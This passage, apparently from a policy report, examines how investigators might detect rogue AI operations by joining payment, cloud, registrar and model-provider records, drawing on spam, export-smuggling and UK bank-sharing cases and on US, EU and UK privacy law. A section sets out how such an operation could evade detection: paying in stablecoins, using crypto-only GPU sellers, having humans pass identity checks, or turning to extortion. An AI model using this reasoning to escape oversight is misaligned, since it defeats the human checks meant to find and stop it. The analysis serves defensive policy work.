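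Cryptography also doesn't solve the problem of choosing whom to put on the lists. If both companies entered all their customers, the overlap would be a list of ordinary people who have a bank account and rent a server. The National Research Council's committee called privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". It reasoned that without a near-perfect profile of the guilty, any search will expose some innocent people to an analyst. The method is therefore most useful for short lists of accounts that each company already suspects.

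Investigators also usually need more than a match. A match can show that a customer appears on both lists, but not that the two companies' records of that customer contradict each other. Other cryptographic methods can compute on the details of matched records without revealing them, but someone has to specify in advance what counts as a contradiction. TIA's researchers had begun work at the PARC research centre on a related idea, a "privacy appliance" that would sit between the analyst and the data, block queries that could identify ordinary citizens and log every search. The work ended when Congress cut off TIA's funding.

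## What joining payment and infrastructure records has achieved against human offenders

Congress ended Total Information Awareness before it had any results. Investigators have since combined payment records with other records to pursue spammers, smugglers and money launderers, and several have published figures. The offenders were all people, so the comparison with an AI has limits, but these cases are still the best available test of whether joining records reveals more than reading them separately.

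### From a spam email to a bank

In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the bank that took the customer's money (*Click Trajectories*). They wanted to know which of the companies a spammer relies on would be hardest to replace.

A single spam email could involve companies in half a dozen countries, each of which saw one ordinary transaction. On 27 October 2010 a network of hacked computers sent out an advert for Viagra, linking to a Russian domain registered nine days earlier. The server that looked up the domain was in China, the shop's website was in Brazil and its payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the package came from Chennai, India.

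The researchers needed no legal powers to collect their records. Anti-spam companies and other partners gave them lists of links found in spam, and they added links from captured spam-sending software that they ran themselves. They gathered nearly 969 million links in three months. Their programs then visited the sites and recorded the name servers and web servers behind each one, and they identified its registrar from public registration data. They linked 69,002 domains selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software to 45 *affiliate programmes* by grouping pages with nearly identical content. These programmes are businesses that run the shops, take the payments and pay spammers a commission on each sale.

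Payment records were harder to get, so the researchers created their own by attempting 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. The company that issued the cards gave the researchers its transaction records, which identified the seller's bank. Each purchase used a different card, so every bank record matched exactly one website. This avoided the false matches that shared cards and addresses cause, but the method works only when investigators can buy from the seller themselves.

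Just 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. That figure assumes that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions.

Combining the records also confirmed the researchers' suspicion that a single programme ran Ultimate Replica, Diamond Replicas and several similar shops. The shops had separate names and websites, but the purchases showed that they used the same email templates and order-number formats. Most replica purchases also went through one bank in St Kitts.

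This is strong evidence that joining records can reveal who is behind apparently unrelated sites, but much weaker evidence that it can find offenders nobody suspects, because the researchers started from messages they already knew to be spam. They also searched no other customer's payments, so their success does little to justify joining records in bulk.

### What happened when the banks came under pressure

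Payment was the bottleneck because spammers found banks harder to replace than domains or servers. Domain registration was also concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a spammer could buy a replacement elsewhere for under a dollar. Rented servers cost as little as $30 a month. A new account to take card payments required checks that lasted days or weeks, and Levchenko and colleagues could not find even a middleman willing to provide one in less than five days. Few banks knowingly accepted such risky sellers, and only one new bank appeared in a further four months of test purchases.

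Closing an account also cost the seller money. *Priceless*, a follow-up study by some of the same researchers (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), reports that banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputed payments. A programme could lose over $1 million this way when it had to leave a bank.

Trademark owners began to exploit this in late 2011. They or their contractors bought goods from a site, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept serving the seller. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes a manager of a drug programme who described fines of $25,000 for every domain selling certain brands. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 complaints against the payment accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

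Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes, and 429 succeeded. When one of a programme's accounts fell out of use, they recorded where its payments went next. The table gives the results as rounded percentages of accounts.

| Next payment | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, after a complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
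|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly led programmes to change banks. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but this is based on only 16 accounts. A failed purchase could also mean that the seller had recognised the investigator.

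Other evidence also suggests that the counterfeit software trade collapsed. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, named Microsoft as the complainant in his slides. Savage (2013) reported that 90% of the programmes had folded and that new ones shut down quickly. One of the Latvian banks the programmes used failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not have caused the whole collapse. But a bank failure doesn't explain why new programmes kept closing. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because the company pursued every programme and every replacement account, whereas complaints against drug sellers were patchier and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

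The drug sellers also adapted. Some asked new customers for a scan of their driving licence, which deterred investigators but also lost them sales, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised their sales with false category codes. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. McCoy (2016) later described rogue payment processors that filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists. Payment was still a bottleneck for sellers, but investigators found it harder to identify their banks.

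### Tagged bank reports on export smuggling

Export smuggling is closer to the AI problem because the offenders are buyers, often hidden behind front companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States tightened its export controls, and some Russian buyers obtained American goods through companies in other countries. Their banks could see who paid whom, but the payment details usually did not specify the goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had enforcement records on exporters and restricted buyers, but it relied on the banks for information about payments.

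In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS sent banks a joint list of warning signs and asked them to add the tag "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" to any suspicious activity report involving those signs. American firms file millions of these reports a year, so the tag let officials find the relevant ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) warned banks that a report about exports might be followed by an investigation and a grand jury subpoena.

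FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* counts 333 tagged reports filed between June 2022 and July 2023, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That total includes attempted payments, and some reports updated earlier ones, so the amount actually paid was probably smaller. One American maker of fluid-transfer parts received payments from Russia until October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia. A single bank could notice that switch, but finding out whether the parts were restricted and whether they had gone on to Russia required other records.

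FinCEN reports that combining the banks' information with BIS enforcement data started new investigations and strengthened existing ones, and that officials detained or seized goods as a result. It doesn't say how many investigations were new, so it is unclear how often the bank's report came first. In May 2023, Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, said that one in three tagged reports had been "directly useful" and led to some action, which he called far above average (Export Compliance Daily, *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says*, 2023). At that rate, about 110 of the 333 reports would be useful. Axelrod was describing his own programme and did not define "useful", but even half that rate would be far higher than the rate for any of the bulk searches in the earlier worked example.

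FinCEN and BIS extended the method to the rest of the world in November 2023 with a second tag, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". Their notice, FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), names AI chips and GPUs among the technologies that banks should scrutinise. The warning signs include:

- a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business
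- a company with little or no presence on the web
- a customer who won't say who will use the goods
- a last-minute change in the route of a payment

The first of these signs is essentially the contradiction test, which would flag a florist buying a hundred H100s. FinCEN and BIS add that no single sign is necessarily suspicious, so banks should look at all the circumstances. A rogue operation that bought GPUs through a new shell company might well show two or three of these signs, but so might an honest start-up that hasn't built its website yet. The notice is about exported goods, and a bank would have less evidence about an operation that rented its GPUs.

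It is hard to tell whether the second tag has helped against chip smuggling, because neither agency seems to have published totals for it or credited it with a chip-smuggling case in 2025 or 2026. The general method is still in use. FinCEN introduced a tag for Chinese money-laundering networks in August 2025 and received over 500 reports with it. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes a May 2026 alert that lists warning signs of companies buying for Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

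### Britain's project with the banks

In May 2024 the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, began combining its own data with account data from seven banks. *Seven banks share data with UK law enforcement in 'dirty money' crackdown* (Ridley and Cruise, 2024) names the banks as Barclays, NatWest, Lloyds, Santander, TSB, Metro Bank and Starling, and describes the sharing as voluntary. A joint team of investigators from the banks and the agency analyses the data.

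PYMNTS's *UK Crime Agency, Banks Cooperate to Identify Organized Crime* quotes Adrian Searle, then head of the NCA's economic crime centre, as saying that the banks share data only on customers who show several clear signs of economic crime. The project therefore falls between bulk joining and a query on suspicion. Nobody has to name a suspect first, but each bank filters its own customers before anyone combines the lists. This resembles the earlier example in which a cloud company's staff had already picked out 100 worrying accounts.

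Within about two months the project had found what might be eight new criminal networks. The National Law Review called them confirmed, but Ridley and Cruise wrote only that the networks might be exploiting the financial system, and the law firm Macfarlanes reported that the NCA was still evaluating them. The two cautious accounts are more plausible so early in a project. If the eight networks were real, joining the records produced the first lead on them, a stronger result than the spam study's. The team also found new leads in ten of the agency's largest existing investigations.

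In its report for 2024–25, the National Crime Agency (NCA) still called the project a pilot, with promising results. According to the NCA's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, the project involves eight banks. Since July 2025 the team has sent investigators over 100 intelligence reports, which led the NCA to open more than 50 pieces of intelligence work. It has also sent banks over 50 reports so that they could adjust their controls. The annual report attributes no arrests, convictions or seizures to the project. It also doesn't give the number of customers whose data the banks shared, or how many of them turned out to be innocent, so outsiders can't work out the false positive rate.

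The same annual report gives firmer results for an older partnership, the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce. It has more than 200 members and supports investigations with information from private companies, which is closer to a query on suspicion. In 2025–26 it contributed, directly or indirectly, to 105 arrests and to identifying 326 new suspects and 1,638 accounts linked to crime. The comparison is uneven because the taskforce has had ten years to develop and has many more members, but starting from an investigation seems so far to have produced more measurable results than searching the banks' combined lists.

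Britain has also started joining records from different industries. In one case, officers at the Thai border seized a box of British SIM cards that was apparently on its way to scam centres. The NCA matched the serial numbers with suppliers, and phone companies shared the SIM numbers with banks and technology companies through a membership body called Stop Scams UK. A phone company can disconnect such a number, but accounts that scammers opened with it elsewhere often stay active. Online platforms can find those accounts by matching their phone numbers against the shared list. A similar list could help against an AI that needs phone numbers to open accounts, but investigators would first have to find some of those numbers, as they did here through the seizure.

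In March 2026 the government announced the Online Crime Centre, a permanent centre for this kind of work. It will bring together data from finance, telecoms, technology and cyber security companies, at first to fight fraud and common online crimes. Detecting a rogue AI would require combining payment and infrastructure records, and the centre would come closer to that than anything the bank project has tried.

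### The fusion centres

American *fusion centres* are the main example of record-joining that produced poor results. With federal support, states and cities set up more than 70 after the September 11 attacks so that police and federal officers could pool crime reports, tips, public records and intelligence. In October 2012 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the findings of a two-year inquiry into what the federal government had gained from them.

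The subcommittee's staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centres had submitted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaching people's legal protections. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports it published had any connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those 94 duplicated information the FBI was already sharing faster. The inquiry found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. The department could not say exactly how much it had spent, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

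One of the inquiry's case studies describes a false match. After a water pump failed in Illinois in November 2011, the state's fusion centre reported that hackers in Russia had sabotaged it, because logs showed a connection to the control system from a Russian IP address five months earlier. The connection came from a contractor who had logged in at the utility's request while on holiday in Russia. The contractor's username was in the log, so a phone call would have revealed the mistake.

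The Department of Homeland Security called the inquiry out of date and misleading, and said the staff had refused to look at relevant intelligence. The inquiry concentrated on reports sent to Washington, so it provides little evidence of how much the centres helped local police with ordinary crime. Even so, their record on terrorism is poor for the money spent, and gathering more data in one place did not guarantee useful leads.

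### What the successful cases had in common

In all the successful projects, people knew what they were looking for. The spam researchers had millions of examples, export officials had lists of restricted companies and previous smuggling cases, and banks have studied money laundering for decades. Fusion centres had very few terrorist plots to learn from, and their staff often reported on whatever information they received.

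The successful projects also narrowed the search before they combined any data. The researchers started from spam, BIS started from reports that a bank had already judged suspicious, and the NCA started from customers who showed several signs of crime. Narrowing the search seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Perhaps one in three tagged reports was useful, although only 333 were filed in a year.

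Only the spam case had a stable bottleneck. It made the offenders much easier to stop, though the NCA and BIS found leads without one. Microsoft could shut down a trade without arresting anyone because the sellers had so few banks left to try, whereas a laundering network identified by the NCA may simply open accounts elsewhere.

Four cases are too few to separate these factors properly. Fusion centres lacked known examples, a bottleneck and usually a suspect, so it is unclear which absence mattered most. They also differed from the other cases in management and the kind of crime they handled. The Illinois pump case suggests that a quick way to check a lead also matters. The spam researchers could confirm a link by making another purchase, and BIS could compare a bank's report with its own records.

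### What a rogue AI operation would offer investigators

Investigators would have no confirmed examples of rogue AI operations to start from, as explained in the previous section. Such an operation would have a bottleneck only if it could not quickly replace one of its suppliers. A few rented GPUs would be easy to replace, like the spammers' hosting, because there are many sellers and some accept crypto without an identity check. Frontier models come from only a few companies, but opening a new account can take minutes, and an open-weight model may be a good enough substitute. Large blocks of GPUs would be harder to replace because long contracts usually involve checking the customer's credit and vetting its company.

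For a rogue AI operation, the closest equivalent to the spammers' bank account may be a verified identity. Many agents struggled with identity checks in the 2025 RepliBench tests, so an operation that lost an identity might need time to get another. But this would hold it up only if most sellers checked identities and no human was willing to pass the checks on its behalf.

Spam sellers were also vulnerable because they had to collect money from ordinary people. In a comment on the Krebs on Security article, Savage said that 96% of one drug programme's revenue came through Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and that sales fell about tenfold when programmes tried other payment methods. An AI buying compute doesn't have this problem, because it needs only one seller that accepts its stablecoins. It would have the problem only if it sold something to the public, and an investigator could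 then make a test purchase and trace the account. Savage made an exception for ransomware, whose victims are frightened enough to learn an unfamiliar payment method, so an AI that made its money by extortion could also avoid the card networks.

Test purchases might still be useful for investigating sellers. Investigators could rent an hour of GPU time from every seller that takes crypto without checking identity, then follow the payment on the public ledger to see which exchange the seller uses. This would cost little and would not expose any customer's records. Investigators would then know which companies to ask once they had a suspect, though the purchases would not identify a rogue customer.

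Investigators seem more likely to have a starting suspect than to meet the other conditions, but only if the rogue operation does something that people notice. A theft victim might report it, a model provider might ban one of its accounts, or it might announce itself on a forum, as the DN42 agent did. Spammers could not avoid attention because they had to reach millions of inboxes. An AI that paid its bills and harmed nobody would not have to reach so many people, and a scheme like the NCA's would then have to rely on cloud and model companies to pick out suspicious customers. These companies could copy the banks' rule that an account must show several signs before anyone shares its details, but they would have to work out which signs to use.

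## What the law allows to be combined

Each company that sells to a rogue AI operation has its own legal rules about whom it may tell. In an invented case, a cloud company in the United States has a customer who rents eight H100s, which cost about $480 a day at the price used earlier. The machines run day and night, and the only logins come from a server at another company. The customer replies to emails fluently within seconds but never answers the phone, and the staff begin to suspect that no human is running the account. A bank issued the card on file to one of its customers. The machines host a website whose domain came from a registrar, and they send steady requests to a model provider that sold the account API credits.

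If the four companies could talk freely, they could probably work out what the account was within a day. Under American law, though, the cloud company may tell the registrar nearly everything in the customer's billing file but usually may not volunteer that file to the FBI. The bank must report suspicious payments to the government but can tell the cloud company very little.

### Whom the cloud company may tell

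The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs companies that offer communications, storage or computer processing to the public. It treats content, such as files on rented machines, differently from customer records, such as a name, card details, IP addresses and login times.

Under the federal statute, a provider may give customer records to anyone except a government body. The cloud company could therefore send a customer's email and IP addresses to the registrar and the model provider and ask whether they recognise them. The statute does not stop technology companies from comparing billing records, whether for one customer or for all of them. Contracts, privacy policies and state privacy laws may restrict this sharing, and a company that shares carelessly could face a lawsuit. The company may not, however, disclose content to any outsider unless an exception applies.

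The exceptions for volunteering information to the government are narrow. The main ones apply if the customer consents, if the company has to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. An AI that pays its rent and attacks nobody would probably fit none of them. The government would then have to demand the records, and it has to show more for the more revealing ones:

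- A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, address, login times, IP addresses and means of payment, including a card number.
- Fuller customer records, such as detailed activity logs, need a court order. Investigators must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
- Content in practice needs a warrant, for which investigators must show probable cause.

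A subpoena therefore produces most of the identifiers needed to match records across datasets. Investigators can also require the company to preserve its records for 90 days, renewable once, while they prepare the paperwork. Starting an investigation is harder, because the company is not allowed to send the records that would give the FBI a reason to investigate. Its lawyers might let it tell the FBI that it has an account worth asking about, without identifying anyone.

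Congress passed the Act before domain registrars or commercial AI models existed, and courts have not settled how it applies to them. A company that only registers domains offers neither communications nor storage, so it could probably give its records directly to the FBI. A model provider processes customers' data on its own computers, which seems to fit the Act's definition of a covered service. However, the Act protects this data only if the provider has no right to use it for other purposes, so prompts that the provider is also allowed to use for training its models might have less protection.

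### What the bank may pass on

The simplest lawful step is for the bank to ask its customer about the payments. A customer who has never heard of the cloud company is probably the victim of card fraud. A customer who says the agent is theirs and can switch it off has shown that the operation isn't rogue. If the cloud account is in the same person's name, their consent lets the bank and the cloud company give records to investigators. The inquiry gets harder when the customer doesn't answer or is a shell company.

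The Right to Financial Privacy Act is the main law governing the government's access to bank records. Congress passed it in 1978, two years after the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not protect such records, as PolicyRisk's *Right to Financial Privacy Act* explains. To get the records, a federal agency needs the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. It must usually notify the customer, who has 10 to 14 days to object in court. Before passing the records to another agency, it must certify that they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, which would complicate a permanent joined database.

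The Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it wouldn't protect an operation that banked through a company. It also doesn't bind state agencies, and it lets a bank give the government a customer's name and a description of the suspected violation without handing over the account history.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when payments totalling at least $5,000 appear to involve criminal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also file one when payments of that size have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, and it can find no reasonable explanation. At $480 a day, the GPU rent would pass $5,000 on the eleventh day. The bank could report the florist with a hundred H100s because the payments were out of character and unexplained, even if it didn't suspect a particular crime.

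The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, notes that the law forbids telling customers they have been reported and that the Right to Financial Privacy Act exempts these reports, so customers have no chance to object in court. The bank must also refuse to tell the cloud company whether it has reported a customer. It may disclose the underlying facts where other law allows, but federal privacy rules restrict banks from sharing an individual's details with outsiders, with an exception for preventing fraud. The bank could therefore confirm that a card was stolen, but it would have much less freedom to discuss a customer whose activity was merely unusual.

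### The two Patriot Act channels

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes it as a "safe harbor from liability", meaning that customers can't successfully sue over sharing that follows the rules. Participation is voluntary, but institutions that take part must register. Only firms that have to run anti-money-laundering programmes are eligible, including banks, card network operators and crypto exchanges. Cloud companies, domain registrars and model providers are not eligible.

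FinCEN widened its reading of section 314(b) on 12 June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a suspicion of fraud is now enough for institutions to share information, even if nobody has identified any money being laundered. One institution may warn another while the activity is still going on, even without reason to think that they share the customer. The section doesn't limit the type of information they may share, except that it excludes the suspicious activity reports themselves. The Treasury Department gives as examples IP addresses and the discovery that several accounts use the same identifying details. The second example is close to the contradiction test in which one wallet pays for accounts under many names.

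In the invented case, the bank could ask a crypto exchange about the deposits that fund the card. It might also learn about the cloud and domain purchases without contacting either seller. A payment company such as Stripe, if registered under section 314(b), could apparently tell the bank which providers the agent had chosen. This would be the closest thing in American law to a private channel between payment and infrastructure records, though the payment company could share only the information it already had.

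The protection is less certain than FinCEN's guidance suggests. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains the reasoning that the section covers money laundering, which involves the proceeds of certain crimes, including fraud. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator quoted in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, cautions that the statute's protection covers laundering rather than fraud and that no court has tested it. A bank might reasonably hesitate to rely on the guidance if it suspected only that a customer was software.

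Section 314(a) requires financial institutions to search their records at the government's request. A law enforcement agency gives FinCEN the name of someone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN sends the name to thousands of institutions. Each has two weeks to check its accounts from the past twelve months and its transactions from the past six and report any match. Institutions report only that a match exists, so investigators need a subpoena for the details. This nationwide search would quickly find a front person's other bank accounts, but investigators must already have a name and suspect that person of terrorism or money laundering.

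Some members of Congress think officials have been avoiding these limits. *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts*, from Coin Center, which advocates for cryptocurrency users, describes a letter in which the members allege that FinCEN and the FBI may have sent banks informal "SAR directives". These supposedly listed broad characteristics and encouraged banks to report any customers who matched. The allegation is unproven, but the way officials ask for reports would also be important for AI. FinCEN can publish warning signs, as it did for export smuggling, and leave banks to judge each customer. A private request to report everyone who rents GPUs and pays from a new wallet would be much closer to a bulk search.

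### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the only American law under which all four companies and the government could exchange information with one another. It lets private organisations share *cyber threat indicators*, such as the addresses and methods an attacker uses, with one another and with the federal government. It overrides other laws that would forbid the sharing, including the Stored Communications Act. It also protects the companies from liability, including under antitrust law, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

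If the account in the invented case started scanning other networks or breaking into them, the cloud company could immediately send the account's IP addresses to the FBI and the bank. The company would first have to remove any personal information it knew was not directly related to the threat. Billing details might qualify as part of an indicator if they helped identify the attack, but a complete purchase history almost certainly would not.

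The Act covers actions that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information on it, but excludes those that only break a consumer service's terms. An AI that used a false name but otherwise rented its machines honestly would therefore probably fall outside the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He also thought Congress should update them for attacks such as the distillation Anthropic reported, in which attackers harvest a model's answers.

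The Act is close to lapsing. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The latest keeps its protections in place until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. A company deciding whether to build a system for AI incidents would face the same uncertainty.

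### When the Constitution requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police searching for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. Since 1976, however, the amendment has mostly not covered purchase records. That year, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not reasonably expect privacy in cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In 1979, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Because of this rule, known as the *third-party doctrine*, investigators can obtain most billing records with a subpoena.

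*Carpenter v. United States* created a large exception in 2018. The police had obtained at least seven days of records showing which masts a suspect's mobile phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed so much about his life and people who carry phones don't really choose to share them.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended that exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone near the scene. They first received records for 19 unnamed devices, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the identities of three users. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining even two hours of such data was a search, but it did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

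The decision is about location data, and the majority repeated *Carpenter*'s view that such data is "qualitatively different" from telephone numbers and bank records. *Miller* therefore still stands, though it has fewer defenders. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why records that a person gives to Google are not "truly shared" when bank records are. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, concludes that the Court is narrowing the third-party doctrine so much that it will rarely apply.

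*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) draws two questions from the opinion: how sensitive the data is, and whether the customer wanted the company to see and use it or merely had to let the company hold it in order to use a service. The second question weighs against protecting card payments, because the customer wants the bank to read and act on them, and cloud invoices are much the same. Both questions favor protecting the files on a rented server, because the Court specifically compared location records to emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own. Login addresses fall somewhere between. On this reading, investigators could still use subpoenas to establish that the same card had paid for GPUs, a domain and API credits, but they would need a warrant to find out what the machines were doing.

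Courts have so far treated crypto accounts like bank accounts. The ABA Banking Journal describes a Coinbase customer who sued the US tax authority after it obtained his records with a summons meant for taxpayers it can't yet name. A district court found that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, so another court might now revisit the question.

Officers would have to treat an account as a person's until they had shown otherwise, even though an AI with nobody behind it presumably has no constitutional right to privacy. They don't know whether anyone is behind the account until they have looked, and the majority in *Chatrie* quoted an older ruling that a search "is good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up.

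### Whether a joined record has more protection than its parts

The *mosaic theory* holds that assembling facts can be a search, even if the government could lawfully have collected each fact separately. A federal appeals court adopted it in 2010, after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The court reasoned that nobody would see all of the suspect's trips, even though anyone might see one of them. The Supreme Court decided the case in 2012 as *United States v. Jones*, and five justices accepted in separate opinions that long-term tracking intruded on privacy.

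The theory fits combined purchase records well, because together they reveal much more about a person than any one payment does. If a court accepted this argument, the government might need a warrant to combine records it could have obtained separately by subpoena.

The majority in *Chatrie* said the Court had never understood Fourth Amendment protection to begin only when an intrusion "goes too far". That leaves little room for the argument that unprotected records become protected once there are enough of them. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of lower-court decisions after *Carpenter*, had already found that many courts looked more at the nature of the information than at the amount. Matthew Tokson, in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), thinks the Court was too quick to dismiss duration. In his example, it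 is clearly lawful for a police officer to photograph a house from the pavement, but it may not be lawful for a hidden camera to watch the same house for months.

The majority was also troubled that the government could choose any few hours it liked from an "all-encompassing database" about everyone's past. A permanent store of joined purchase records would be much like that database. A court that wanted to protect such a store could say that it differs in kind from a bank statement, without counting the records in it. This seems a better argument than the original mosaic theory, but no court has yet applied it to purchases. The argument would be much weaker against an investigator who joined four companies' billing records on one suspect.

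*Chatrie* also left open how the rules apply to *reverse searches*, in which the police start from some behaviour and ask a company who did it. Laperruque and Ringrose list searches by keyword, IP address and even AI prompt. Asking a cloud company for every customer who rented GPUs and logged in only from other servers would also be a reverse search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the later steps of the Virginia search unlawful because the officers chose for themselves whose records to open next. They first asked for more data on all 19 devices and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. By that reasoning, investigators who moved from one suspicious account to linked accounts would need a judge's approval at each step that required protected data.

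The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies that combine records on their own initiative, but it applies if they are effectively working for the government. Officials therefore could not avoid it by asking a group of companies to run the search for them.

### Buying the records

American agencies sometimes buy data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The Stored Communications Act forbids a cloud company to give customer records to the FBI but lets it sell them to a data broker. The Act generally doesn't cover a broker that then sells them to the FBI.

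*Chatrie* did not address these purchases. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that its reasoning should cover them, since it makes little sense for a person's rights to depend on whether the government paid. They expect agencies to resist. Immigration officials, for example, have argued that location data tied to an advertising identifier differs from data tied to a phone number. Challenges will also be slow, because agencies keep the purchases secret and few people learn they have grounds to sue.

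An agency could buy only some of the data it needs to detect rogue AI operations. Companies openly sell domain registration histories, internet traffic data and analysis of public blockchains, so an agency could combine these without a warrant or a subpoena. The two most useful sources, bank records and cloud login records, are harder to buy because privacy rules restrict what banks can sell about named individuals, and cloud companies would lose customers if they sold login records. An agency could use purchased data to link a wallet to a group of domains, but it would still need a subpoena to find out who had rented the machines.

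### The same account in Europe

Suppose the cloud company is in Ireland and the bank is in Germany. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as governments, so the cloud company and the registrar can no longer exchange data so easily. Under its principle of *purpose limitation*, a company must state why it is collecting personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The cloud company collected the card details to bill for servers. To share them in a search for rogue AI, it would have to show that this purpose was compatible with billing, or have the customer's consent or a specific law that allowed it.

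Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the customer would expect, how sensitive the data is, what the consequences might be and what safeguards exist. The company also needs a legal basis for sharing, most likely its "legitimate interests", which must be weighed against the customer's. Under the GDPR, these interests include preventing fraud, protecting network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities. A company could probably send a short message about one account lawfully if it had good reasons for suspicion. Pooling every customer's records to look for patterns would almost certainly be unlawful, because companies may process only the data they need. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so its lawyers would probably be cautious even about the short message.

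The GDPR protects living people and not AIs, but the name and card on an account used by an AI belong, or appear to belong, to a person. The company therefore has to treat the data as personal until it learns otherwise. An AI's lack of protection is of limited help under the Fourth Amendment for the same reason. Records that concern only a limited company are mostly outside the GDPR.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation gives banks a clearer way to share information. From 10 July 2027, its Article 75 will let them form *partnerships for information sharing*, which may also include public authorities such as financial intelligence units. Members will be able to exchange customers' identities, transactions and the reasons for suspicion. They may share only what is strictly necessary, and only about customers who seem to present a higher risk or whose risk they cannot judge without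 more information. Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts, and a bank must make its own assessment before acting against a customer based on another member's information.

Membership is open to firms that have duties under the regulation, such as banks and crypto companies. Cloud companies, registrars and model providers have no such duties, so a German bank will be able to share its suspicions with another bank but not with a company that rents out GPUs.

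Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one country directly order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days and in an emergency within eight hours. It covers domain registrars as well as hosting and communications services, but it excludes financial services and applies only within criminal proceedings. A German prosecutor could use it to get records from the Irish cloud company and a French registrar, but would need a different procedure for a bank in Spain.

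### Britain's wider gateway

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets British businesses covered by the money-laundering rules share customer information with each other, either directly or through a shared database. Technology companies are again not covered. A business can share information when another requests it, or to warn others when concerns about economic crime have led it to close or restrict an account or refuse a customer. In either case, the customer can't sue it for breach of confidence, though data protection law still applies.

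Britain differs more from the United States in how companies may approach the authorities. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, anyone, including banks, cloud companies and registrars, may give the National Crime Agency information for the purposes of its work without breaching a duty of confidence. If all four companies in the invented case were British, each could separately report its suspicions to the agency, which could combine them. No rule like the American one would force the cloud company to wait for a demand. However, data protection law would limit how much the companies sent, and the information would have to serve the agency's work against serious and organised crime.

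### If there is nobody to accuse

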